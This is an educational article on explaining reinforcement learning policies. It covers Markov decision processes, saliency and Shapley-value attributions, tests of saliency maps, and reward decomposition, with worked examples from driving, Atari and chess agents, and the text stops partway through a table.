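# Explaining reinforcement learning policies: concepts, policy summaries and local attributions

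## What is there to explain in a reinforcement learning policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Policies play video games, control robots, drive simulated cars and, more recently, write text. Most are neural networks, which contain thousands or billions of unlabeled numbers.

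Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make these policies understandable. Some methods score how much each part of the input, or each type of expected reward, contributed to a single action. Others choose a few situations that show how the policy behaves overall. A third group translates the quantities inside the network, or inside the reward, into ideas that people already use, such as "a ghost is near". All of these methods start from the same mathematical object.

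### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that acts in steps and receives a numerical reward after each one. One example is Farama's *Highway*, a driving simulator that by default puts a car on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles. Septon, Huber and colleagues trained four agents in this simulator, each with a different set of rewards, for their 2022 paper *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their "Fast and Furious" agent earns 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-most lane. It loses 3 points if it crashes, which also ends the drive.

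An MDP has five ingredients:

- A set of states $S$. The driving agent's state is 25 numbers. In the version of the simulator that Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, built, these are the presence, position and velocity of the agent's own car and of the four nearest vehicles ahead.
- A set of actions $A$: lane left, lane right, faster, slower, or idle.
- A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Here it covers the physics of the car and the habits of the other drivers.
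- A reward function $R$, which returns the points.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to carry everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

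The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Two further functions measure how good a situation is under that policy. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and follows its policy afterwards.

The Q-value is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

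$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Suppose, for example, that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the Fast and Furious car could collect 8 points at every step. Its return would be $8/(1-0.9) = 80$. An action that crashes the car has a Q-value of −3, because nothing follows it. Crashing therefore lowers the return by 83 points, and only 3 of them come from the penalty. Someone who saw only the reward table, with 8 for speed and −3 for a crash, would probably expect the car to drive far more recklessly.

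Septon and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which takes the 25 numbers as input and outputs a Q-value for each of the five actions. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. Policy gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead learn the action probabilities directly, as Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This makes explanation methods that rely on Q-values harder to use, since these networks don't output them.

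### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

Much of explainable AI developed around classifiers, programs that take in one photograph and return one label. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues trace this emphasis to a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and argue that it led to the neglect of sequential decisions. For a classifier, a list of the input features that drove the label is a reasonable explanation. If the highway agent moves left, a similar list might usefully identify the gap to the car in front, but it would not show what the move was for. The agent may have moved for the 5 points, or to reach an open lane where it could speed up for the next ten steps. Baier and colleagues make the general point that feature attribution does not show how an action serves a long-term objective.

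Delayed reward can make an action better or worse than its immediate reward suggests. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives an example on a five-by-five grid. One special square gives 10 points and sends the agent to a spot near the edge, where it loses a point each time it bumps into the wall. Another gives 5 points and sends the agent somewhere safer. For an agent that moves at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the 10-point square has a value of 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward, while the 5-point square has a value of 5.3, which is slightly more.

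Actions also determine which states come next. A classifier's label for one photograph has no influence on the next one, whereas a driving policy's actions affect what it sees later. A timid driver rarely sees the tight gaps that a fast one sees every minute. Rachum and colleagues point out that a policy may develop arbitrary, even nonsensical, responses to situations it never visits. Any account of "how the agent behaves" therefore depends on which agent's situations the explainer samples.

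Some puzzling behaviour is visible only across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of all queries with *The Final Countdown*. The song is a defensible choice each time, so only its frequency needs explaining.

The reward may be opaque too. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved and to let the agent work out how to achieve it. The agent's method is therefore hard to infer from the reward. Septon and colleagues met this problem in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where a normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5, and a ghost between 20 and 160. An agent that learned from these rewards went mainly for the normal pills because the maze has so many of them. To find out which rewards their agents prioritized, the researchers had to watch several full games and inspect the Q-values.

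A training run by Rachum and colleagues shows the same thing on the highway. Their reward at each step was

$$r_t = -1 \cdot [\text{crash}] + 0.4 \cdot \text{speed} + 0.1 \cdot \text{lane}$$

with speed and lane each running from 0 to 1. Over the first million steps the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps survival had reached 0.85. Then the agent learned to drive faster and began to crash more often, because the extra speed earned more than the extra crashes cost. An engineer who looked at one of these crashes and asked what the network had failed to see would be asking the wrong question.

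### Features, concepts and types of explanation

A *feature* is any quantity that the policy or the reward function computes with, from a pixel to a direction in the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce). A *concept* is a property of a state or of behaviour that a person can name and recognise. The distance to the car ahead, for example, is both. Most features in a network that plays from raw pixels are not concepts, and many concepts, such as "boxed in", may not correspond to any single feature. Some researchers build the correspondence into the design with a concept bottleneck policy, which predicts named concepts and chooses its action from those predictions alone.

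Explanations differ in scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one action in one state; a *global* explanation describes how the agent behaves across many states. They also differ in origin. A *built-in* explanation comes from the structure of the policy itself, which somebody has to arrange before or during training, while a *post-hoc* explanation comes from analysing a policy that already exists. The two distinctions are independent of each other, so they give four combinations:

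| | Built in | Post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Reward decomposition: the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward | Saliency map: an image that marks the pixels that influenced an action |
| Global | A policy that is itself a small decision tree | Policy summary: a few chosen scenes of the agent at work; surrogate policy: a simple model that imitates the original |

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* reserves "interpretability" for the built-in kind and "explainability" for the post-hoc kind, but many papers use the two words interchangeably.

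The surveys also disagree on how to divide the field. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by the part of the learning problem they expose. Their "feature importance" category covers the immediate context of single actions, "learning process and MDP" covers influential training experiences and components such as the reward, and "policy level" covers long-term behaviour. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of steps or one action) and then by how they explain it.

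The two surveys classify some methods differently. Milani and colleagues put VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, under feature importance, because the tree shows which features decided each action. Saulières puts it under policy, because its main product is a readable version of the whole policy. Milani and colleagues also place reward decomposition under the learning process, while Saulières places it under the explanation of actions. Neither survey is wrong. A decision tree gives both local and global explanations, so it is more useful to ask what each method explains than which category it belongs to.

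Rachum and colleagues pooled these two surveys with a third and counted papers by target: 192 on policies, 105 on actions, 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories and 3 on objectives, which is strikingly few given how misleading a reward table can be. They also argue for adding a missing target, recurring behaviour, which they define as any function $m(\pi)$ that turns a policy into a number. For tailgating, $m$ could be the average probability that the agent does *not* brake when another car is close ahead. This definition makes "why does it tailgate?" a precise question, but they have not yet built a method to answer it.

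### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation can fail by misdescribing the policy, or by describing it correctly without helping the reader understand it. *Faithfulness* is the extent to which an explanation matches what the policy computes. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but unhelpful.

The opposite failure is more dangerous because the explanation is pleasant to read. Ehsan and colleagues, whose method Saulières describes, asked people to think aloud while they performed an agent's task, then trained a network to produce similar remarks about the agent's own moves. The output sounds like a person giving reasons, but those reasons come from the people who supplied the remarks, and nothing ties them to the policy. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations may increase trust without justifying it.

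Surrogate policies fall between these extremes. A decision tree may choose the same action as the network in nearly every state but compute it differently, so agreement on actions is only limited evidence that the two make decisions in the same way. Surrogates also trade accuracy for readability. Saulières reports that, among trees imitating an agent in a Mario game, deeper trees came closer to the agent's performance but were harder to follow.

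An explanation's usefulness depends on its reader, so researchers can only measure it with people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in just 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed, and say that asking participants whether an explanation *felt* helpful is not enough. A better test is to check the participant's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the agent works, by asking for predictions, rankings or descriptions.

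### Who wants an explanation, and of what

Whether an explanation is useful depends on who it is for. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) contrasts developers, who want to verify how a system works, with users, who want assurance that they can trust its outputs. Most of the evidence on these needs comes from machine learning in general, and little is specific to reinforcement learning. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes practitioners' expectations as largely unclear, and is itself based on interviews with ten practitioners.

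A developer whose highway agent has started to crash needs to know whether the fault lies in the inputs, the training or the reward, which usually takes both local and global explanations. An operator's question is narrower. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes pulp mill workers who can accept or reject recommended actions. These workers may want to know why the system recommended one action over the one they would have preferred. Even people in the same job differ in how often they want explanations. In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022), operators wanted short texts, but those at one plant wanted them much more often than those at another, where people would probably ask only when something went wrong.

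Explanations serve the people affected by a decision least well. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers auditing models before release, and seldom to end users. If an automated car hits a pedestrian, a saliency map might help an accident investigator but would be of little use to the pedestrian. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites the IEEE P7001 standard, which lists accident investigators as a separate group alongside end users, bystanders, safety certifiers and lawyers. The paper also cites interviews in which people shifted between roles and wanted global explanations that refer to particular cases.

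### From games and robots to language models

The methods in this field were developed on Atari games, driving simulators and robots. Many of today's largest policies trained by reinforcement learning are language models, and the same formalism applies to them with little change. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text.

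A language model's policy is harder to explain than the highway agent's. The highway agent has five actions and gets a reward at every step. A language model chooses from its entire vocabulary, and in the reasoning tasks of *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) the basic reward comes only with the final outcome. Sometimes that reward is a simple rule, such as a check for the correct answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes other cases, in which the reward comes from a second model, often one that itself started as a language model. Explaining the policy in terms of reward would then require explaining another neural network first.

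Reward also explains only part of a policy's behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) links the success of this training to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability, so some of the final policy's behaviour must come from the text it learned from earlier. Cheng and colleagues call explaining reinforcement learning in language models an open challenge. Work on the internals has begun at a small scale. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trains models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe and examines their internal features at each checkpoint, to see whether the training produces reasoning or an adaptation to surface details of the prompt.

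## Which parts of the input drove an action?

An attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output of the policy, such as the probability of braking. When the input is an image, the scores make up a saliency map. The four main methods use gradients, alter the input, pass relevance backwards through the network, or compute Shapley values. These methods can give different scores for the same action in the same state, because each uses a different definition of contribution.

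### Gradients

The simplest score is a slope. For an output $f$ and an input feature $x_i$, the gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. It is cheap, since one backward pass through the network yields the slope for every pixel at once. Gradient maps were the main way to visualise deep reinforcement learning agents until Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, criticised them as hard to interpret. Changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce a picture that the game could never display, so the slope describes a change with no physical meaning.

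The gradient can also be zero for the input that caused the action. Suppose a car always brakes when the gap ahead is under 10 metres, and the gap is now 5 metres. Changing the gap by a centimetre would not affect the braking, so the gradient is zero, even though the gap is the only reason the car brakes.

Gradients are still in use, often in a modified form that multiplies each slope by the feature's value. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (2026) applies this to neural policies for combinatorial optimisation, where a solution has to respect constraints such as a truck's capacity. For each constraint, the method adds up the absolute values of these products over the features that belong to it, then multiplies the total by an estimate of how tightly the constraint binds. This gives one score per constraint, which is easier to read than one per feature. But because absolute values remove the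 signs, a reader can't tell whether a constraint pushed towards the action or against it.

### Blurring and removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how the output responds. They need no access to the inside of the network.

The difficulty is to remove information without adding any. A grey square over part of a frame hides what was there, but it also adds four new edges. Greydanus and colleagues therefore used a blur. For a frame $I$ and a pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

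$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

where $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. The frame keeps its sharpness everywhere except for one soft smudge, which makes the policy less certain where an object is. The saliency of the spot is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

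where $\pi_u$ stands for the raw scores that the network assigns to the actions before it turns them into probabilities. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 frame, which makes 256 smudges per map. They made a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of the state's value.

The researchers' Pong agent often won with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency map showed that, as the ball approached, the policy depended on little except the position of the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that several weak agents did not track the ghosts. The researchers then rechecked the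 reward and found that being caught carried no penalty.

They also built a test with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most probable move, then trained networks to imitate the expert. Control networks were trained the same way but with random hints. Both kinds played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the networks that relied on them. The researchers then showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48% chose the agent that relied on hints and 36% chose the control. With the maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on hints and 58% chose the control. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may explain some of the change.

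A weakness of the blur score is that it adds up the changes to all the actions, including those the agent did not take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen has no part in the trap, but earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

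Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), has two parts. The first, specificity, measures whether removing a feature makes the chosen action $\hat a$ less attractive *relative to* the alternatives. It converts the Q-values into shares and takes the drop in the chosen action's share between the original state $s$ and the altered state $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

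The second, relevance, penalises features whose removal mostly reshuffles the other actions. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the shares among those other actions change, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

If three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the best move has a share of 0.67. If removing a piece lowers all three values by 1, the shares stay the same, so $\Delta p$ and the score are both zero, which is the right result for the white queen.

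The relevance penalty is weaker. Suppose that removing another piece leaves the best move's value at 2 but raises the second move's from 1 to 4. The penalty is meant to suppress pieces like this, but with $\Delta p = 0.55$ and $K = 0.81$, it lowers the score only from 0.71 to 0.65. How much the penalty matters depends on the number of moves and the scale of the Q-values.

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with a SARFA map, 41% with a map from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with a map of the raw change in the chosen move's Q-value. The paper's text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than none, but its figures show that they were far worse, so misleading maps evidently hurt players' performance.

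These results measure usefulness, and a map can help a player find a good move without matching how Stockfish found it. SARFA can't score an empty square because there is no piece to remove. It removes one piece at a time, so it can miss pieces that matter only together.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and works back to the input, dividing the output's value among the units that produced it. In its basic form, a unit $j$ with activation $a_j$ receives relevance from each unit $k$ in the layer above in proportion to what it contributed there:

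$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection. The fractions for each $k$ add up to 1, so every layer has the same total. This is the conservation rule:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

Suppose a small network computes a Q-value for braking from the closeness of the car ahead, which is 2, and the wetness of the road, which is 1. One hidden unit adds the two inputs and gets 3. Another copies the closeness and gets 2. The Q-value is twice the adding unit plus the copying unit, or 8. Working backwards, we assign 6 of the 8 to the adding unit and 2 to the copying unit. Closeness supplied two thirds of the adding unit's input, so it gets 4 of the 6, plus all 2 from the copying unit. The final scores are 6 for closeness and 2 for wetness, which add up to the Q-value. In a network this simple, multiplying each input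 by its gradient gives the same scores.

Conservation keeps the total relevance constant on the way down, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total, since 5 and 3 also add up to 8. Variants of the method divide it by different rules and so produce different maps. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) mention in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that Huber had already tried one such variant with people, in a Pac-Man study that combined saliency maps with policy summaries.

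### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a policy, the players are input features and the payoff is an output of the policy.

Suppose the probability of braking is 0.2 when the policy has neither feature, 0.7 when it has only "car ahead", 0.3 when it has only "wet road", and 0.9 when it has both. The two features together add 0.7, and the task is to divide that fairly. Reveal the features one at a time, in both possible orders:

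| Order | Added by "car ahead" | Added by "wet road" |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, then wet road | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Wet road, then car ahead | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.7, as they should. Removing one feature at a time from the full input would give 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. This total is 0.1 too high because it double-counts the extra effect of having both features.

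For a set $F$ of features and a function $v(C)$ that gives the output when only the features in $C$ are available, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before feature $i$. Shapley proved that only this division satisfies all four of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the total change. Features that always add the same amount must get the same share, and a feature that never adds anything must get zero. The shares for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.

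Everything then depends on $v$. A policy needs a full input, so somebody has to decide what it would do with part of one.

#### Three games with three answers

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) found that earlier papers had applied Shapley values to policies or value functions without working out what the results meant. Its framework, SVERL, separates three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, its performance, and a prediction of its performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extended SVERL and renamed performance "outcomes".

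They illustrate it with a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the car turns right. The sign at the second junction points left and gives 2 miles, and the car turns left and reaches its goal. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the goal. A left turn at the first junction would have led to the goal by an equally short route, but a right turn at the second would have taken the car off the map.

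The two features are the sign's direction and its distance. They always get equal scores in this example, so the table gives one score, which applies to each feature.

| What the game explains | What "removing" a feature means | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of the turn taken | Average the action probabilities over all the states the agent visits that match the remaining features | +0.25 | +0.25 |
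| Performance: the return the agent gets | Let the agent act on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in this state, and normally everywhere else | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: the estimated return | Average the value estimates over the matching states, with no change to how the agent acts | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences the turn but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally good. It also lowers the predicted return, because it reveals that the car is still far from the goal. Someone who confused the sign's effects on the action, the return and the predicted return would misunderstand the agent.

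That mistake can give a feature a nonzero score when it doesn't affect the action, or a score of zero when it does. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving north is always best. Shapley values applied to the Q-value give the agent's vertical position a score of −0.5 in one square, because knowing the position lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. Yet the agent would go north without knowing it. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every position and so is every feature's score. By contrast, when the player has to block a line, the performance game gives the highest scores to the opponent's two marks, as most people would expect.

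#### A feature the policy never reads

The car in the example follows only the direction on the sign. The behaviour game still assigns half the credit to the distance, because "10 miles" is enough to identify the junction and therefore the turn.

An alternative is to fill in a missing feature with its value from a random state, whatever the other features are. SHAP, a popular software package, works this way. In the example, it would assign all of the 0.5 to the direction and none to the distance, which matches what the policy computes. But this requires evaluating the policy on a sign that points left and reads 10 miles, and no such sign exists. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over real states. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little.

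The better choice depends on the purpose. An engineer checking whether a network depends on a faulty distance sensor should worry about a method that assigns importance to sensors the network ignores. Someone who wants to know what information was enough to determine the action may well prefer that method.

#### Cost, and recent uses

Exact Shapley values require an output for every subset of features. The highway agent's 25 inputs have about 34 million subsets, and each requires averaging over states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the output for any subset and another to produce the Shapley values directly. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. On the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion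 states, training needed about as many updates as on versions with 24 and 30 features.

Nobody can compute the exact values for the largest game, so the method's accuracy there is unknown. The network that produces the Shapley values learns from the subset network's estimates, so a low training error shows only that the two networks agree. Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to replace the subset network with a single sampled state. In the small game, this halved the training time and removed the error from the subset network's estimates.

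Explanations also go out of date while a policy is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent. When the networks received one or two updates for each policy update, the error jumped whenever the policy improved quickly. Ten updates kept the error fairly low.

Other recent papers apply Shapley values to new kinds of policy. *ReShap* (2026) is for policies with many inputs and several actions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for industrial compressed air. It attributes single decisions, averages the scores over many inputs, and tracks each feature's score through a control schedule to show when the feature starts or stops mattering. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the scores during training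 to set each input's weight. Attribution errors can then affect the policy as well as the explanation, and the paper's analysis includes a separate term for them.

Averaging local attributions can fail to produce a global explanation. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores always average to zero over the states the agent visits, because the scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour and these cancel out. A useful global ranking has to ignore the signs or average over a different set of states.

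### Testing the maps

By 2019, researchers routinely used saliency maps as evidence of what game-playing agents had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty of them included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments, using versions of two Atari games that let them edit the game's state. In Breakout, agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. A popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. The highlight became fainter when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore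 it.

This result counts against the interpretation more than against the map. The network may have learned to respond to a gap in one particular place. If so, the map was faithful and its readers generalised too far.

Their second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of where to go next. The researchers reset the display at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died sooner. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The map correctly showed that the policy depended on the score, but gave almost no indication of what would happen if the score were different.

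A test of a third apparent pattern, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. Moving the enemies closer also had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

#### Randomised weights

The sanity check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, is a more basic test. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output, and draws a new map after each one. If the map still looks the same, it can't reflect what the network learned. Huber and colleagues report that this test was failed by both some gradient methods and some relevance propagation methods that Sixt and colleagues examined in 2020.

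Huber and colleagues applied it to five perturbation methods, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Most of the maps changed a great deal, as they should. Only Greydanus and colleagues' blur method produced maps that changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer influences the action most directly. The cause was the method's formula, which adds up changes across all actions. The problem largely went away when Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action, which supports the criticism that Puri and colleagues had illustrated with chess pieces.

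Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

#### Uncovering the important pixels first

To compare the methods more closely, Huber and colleagues started with a completely covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They tracked two outputs separately because a Q-value combines how good the state is with how much better the action is than the others. The second quantity, the *advantage*, is the Q-value minus the value of the state. They ran the test with both black and random noise as the cover.

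The results for Pac-Man show how much these choices matter. "Occlusion" slides a black patch over the frame, RISE uses many random masks, and the bottom row is a map of random scores. The results don't include LIME, the fifth method.

| Method | Q-value, black cover | Q-value, noise cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
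| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Under black cover, occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. Under noise, both did worse than the random map. When occlusion then used a grey patch and SARFA a noisy one, their Pac-Man scores under noise rose to 2.98 and 1.12 respectively, but their scores under black cover fell to about the level of a random map. Scores varied a lot from state to state.

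A perturbation map describes how sensitive the policy is to one kind of damage. It isn't clear which kind is right, since a half-covered frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training, and Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's output for such images may not be meaningful. The difference between the two outputs is easier to interpret. The displayed score is a good clue to the value of the state but little help in deciding which way to turn. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the score, while the other methods regularly did.

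### What a faithful attribution leaves out

A map can pass all these tests and correctly identify a ghost as the reason Ms. Pac-Man turned left, without showing whether the agent was running away from the ghost or, having just eaten a power pill, chasing it for points. The map could highlight the same pixels in both cases, and a signed score wouldn't distinguish them, since the ghost raised the probability of turning left either way.

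Beechey and colleagues encountered this gap in Minesweeper. In one position, the performance game gave negative scores to unopened squares that hid mines. They guessed that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, which would lower the agent's return. The scores did not establish this, because other explanations would also have fitted them, so they computed separate attributions for the probability of opening each square. Those attributions agreed with the guess.

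Attribution also doesn't show what the agent stands to gain. SVERL's performance game comes closest of the methods here because it measures a feature's contribution in units of return, but that return is a single total. If the ghost adds 20 points, they could come from eating the ghost or from surviving to collect more pills. Telling these apart requires splitting the return by type of reward.

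## What did the agent expect to gain from an action?

Reward decomposition splits an action's Q-value into one expected return for each type of reward. If a Ms. Pac-Man agent has separate Q-values for ghosts and pills, a left turn to chase a ghost has a high ghost value, while the advantage of a left turn to escape a ghost appears in the pill value.

### One Q-value for each type of reward

The method applies when the reward is a sum of components. On the highway, these might be points for speed, for changing lanes and for keeping right. If $C$ is the set of components, then

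$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

The second equation follows from the first because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Each $Q^\pi_c$ is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type $c$. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that each component can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the components add up to the total. A bonus for driving fast *in the right-hand lane* would therefore need its own component.

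The idea began as a way to speed up learning. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gave a network a separate output, or head, for each component of the reward. A head that predicts the reward from one piece of fruit needs only the positions of the agent and that fruit as input, which makes its task much easier. The agent adds up the heads' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In Ms. Pac-Man, with a head for every object in the maze and a lot of built-in knowledge about the game, the agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player.

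These heads can be misleading as explanations, as Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues showed in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. During training, each component's Q-value moves towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the next action $a'$:

$$\text{target}_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

The meaning of the result depends on which next action the target assumes:

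| Method | Next action assumed | What the component values forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | The best one for that component alone | A different imaginary policy for each component |
| Decomposed SARSA | The one the agent takes in training, including random exploratory moves | The agent as it behaved while exploring |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The best one for the total | The policy the agent will follow |

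Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent with the hybrid architecture stood directly below a treasure but kept walking into a wall until the episode ended, so it collected neither treasure nor gold. Its treasure head gave every move a similar value, because the treasure would still be there a step later. Its gold head gave extra value to every move that kept the game going, because the agent could still go back for gold. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the game, so that move had the lowest total value.

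drQ avoids this by making every component assume the same next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the Q-values are stored in a table, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world the network version's component values also ended up almost exactly right.

### From Q-values to reasons

Suppose the highway agent can go faster or move one lane to the right, and its component Q-values are as follows:

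| | Speed | Lane change | Keeping right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
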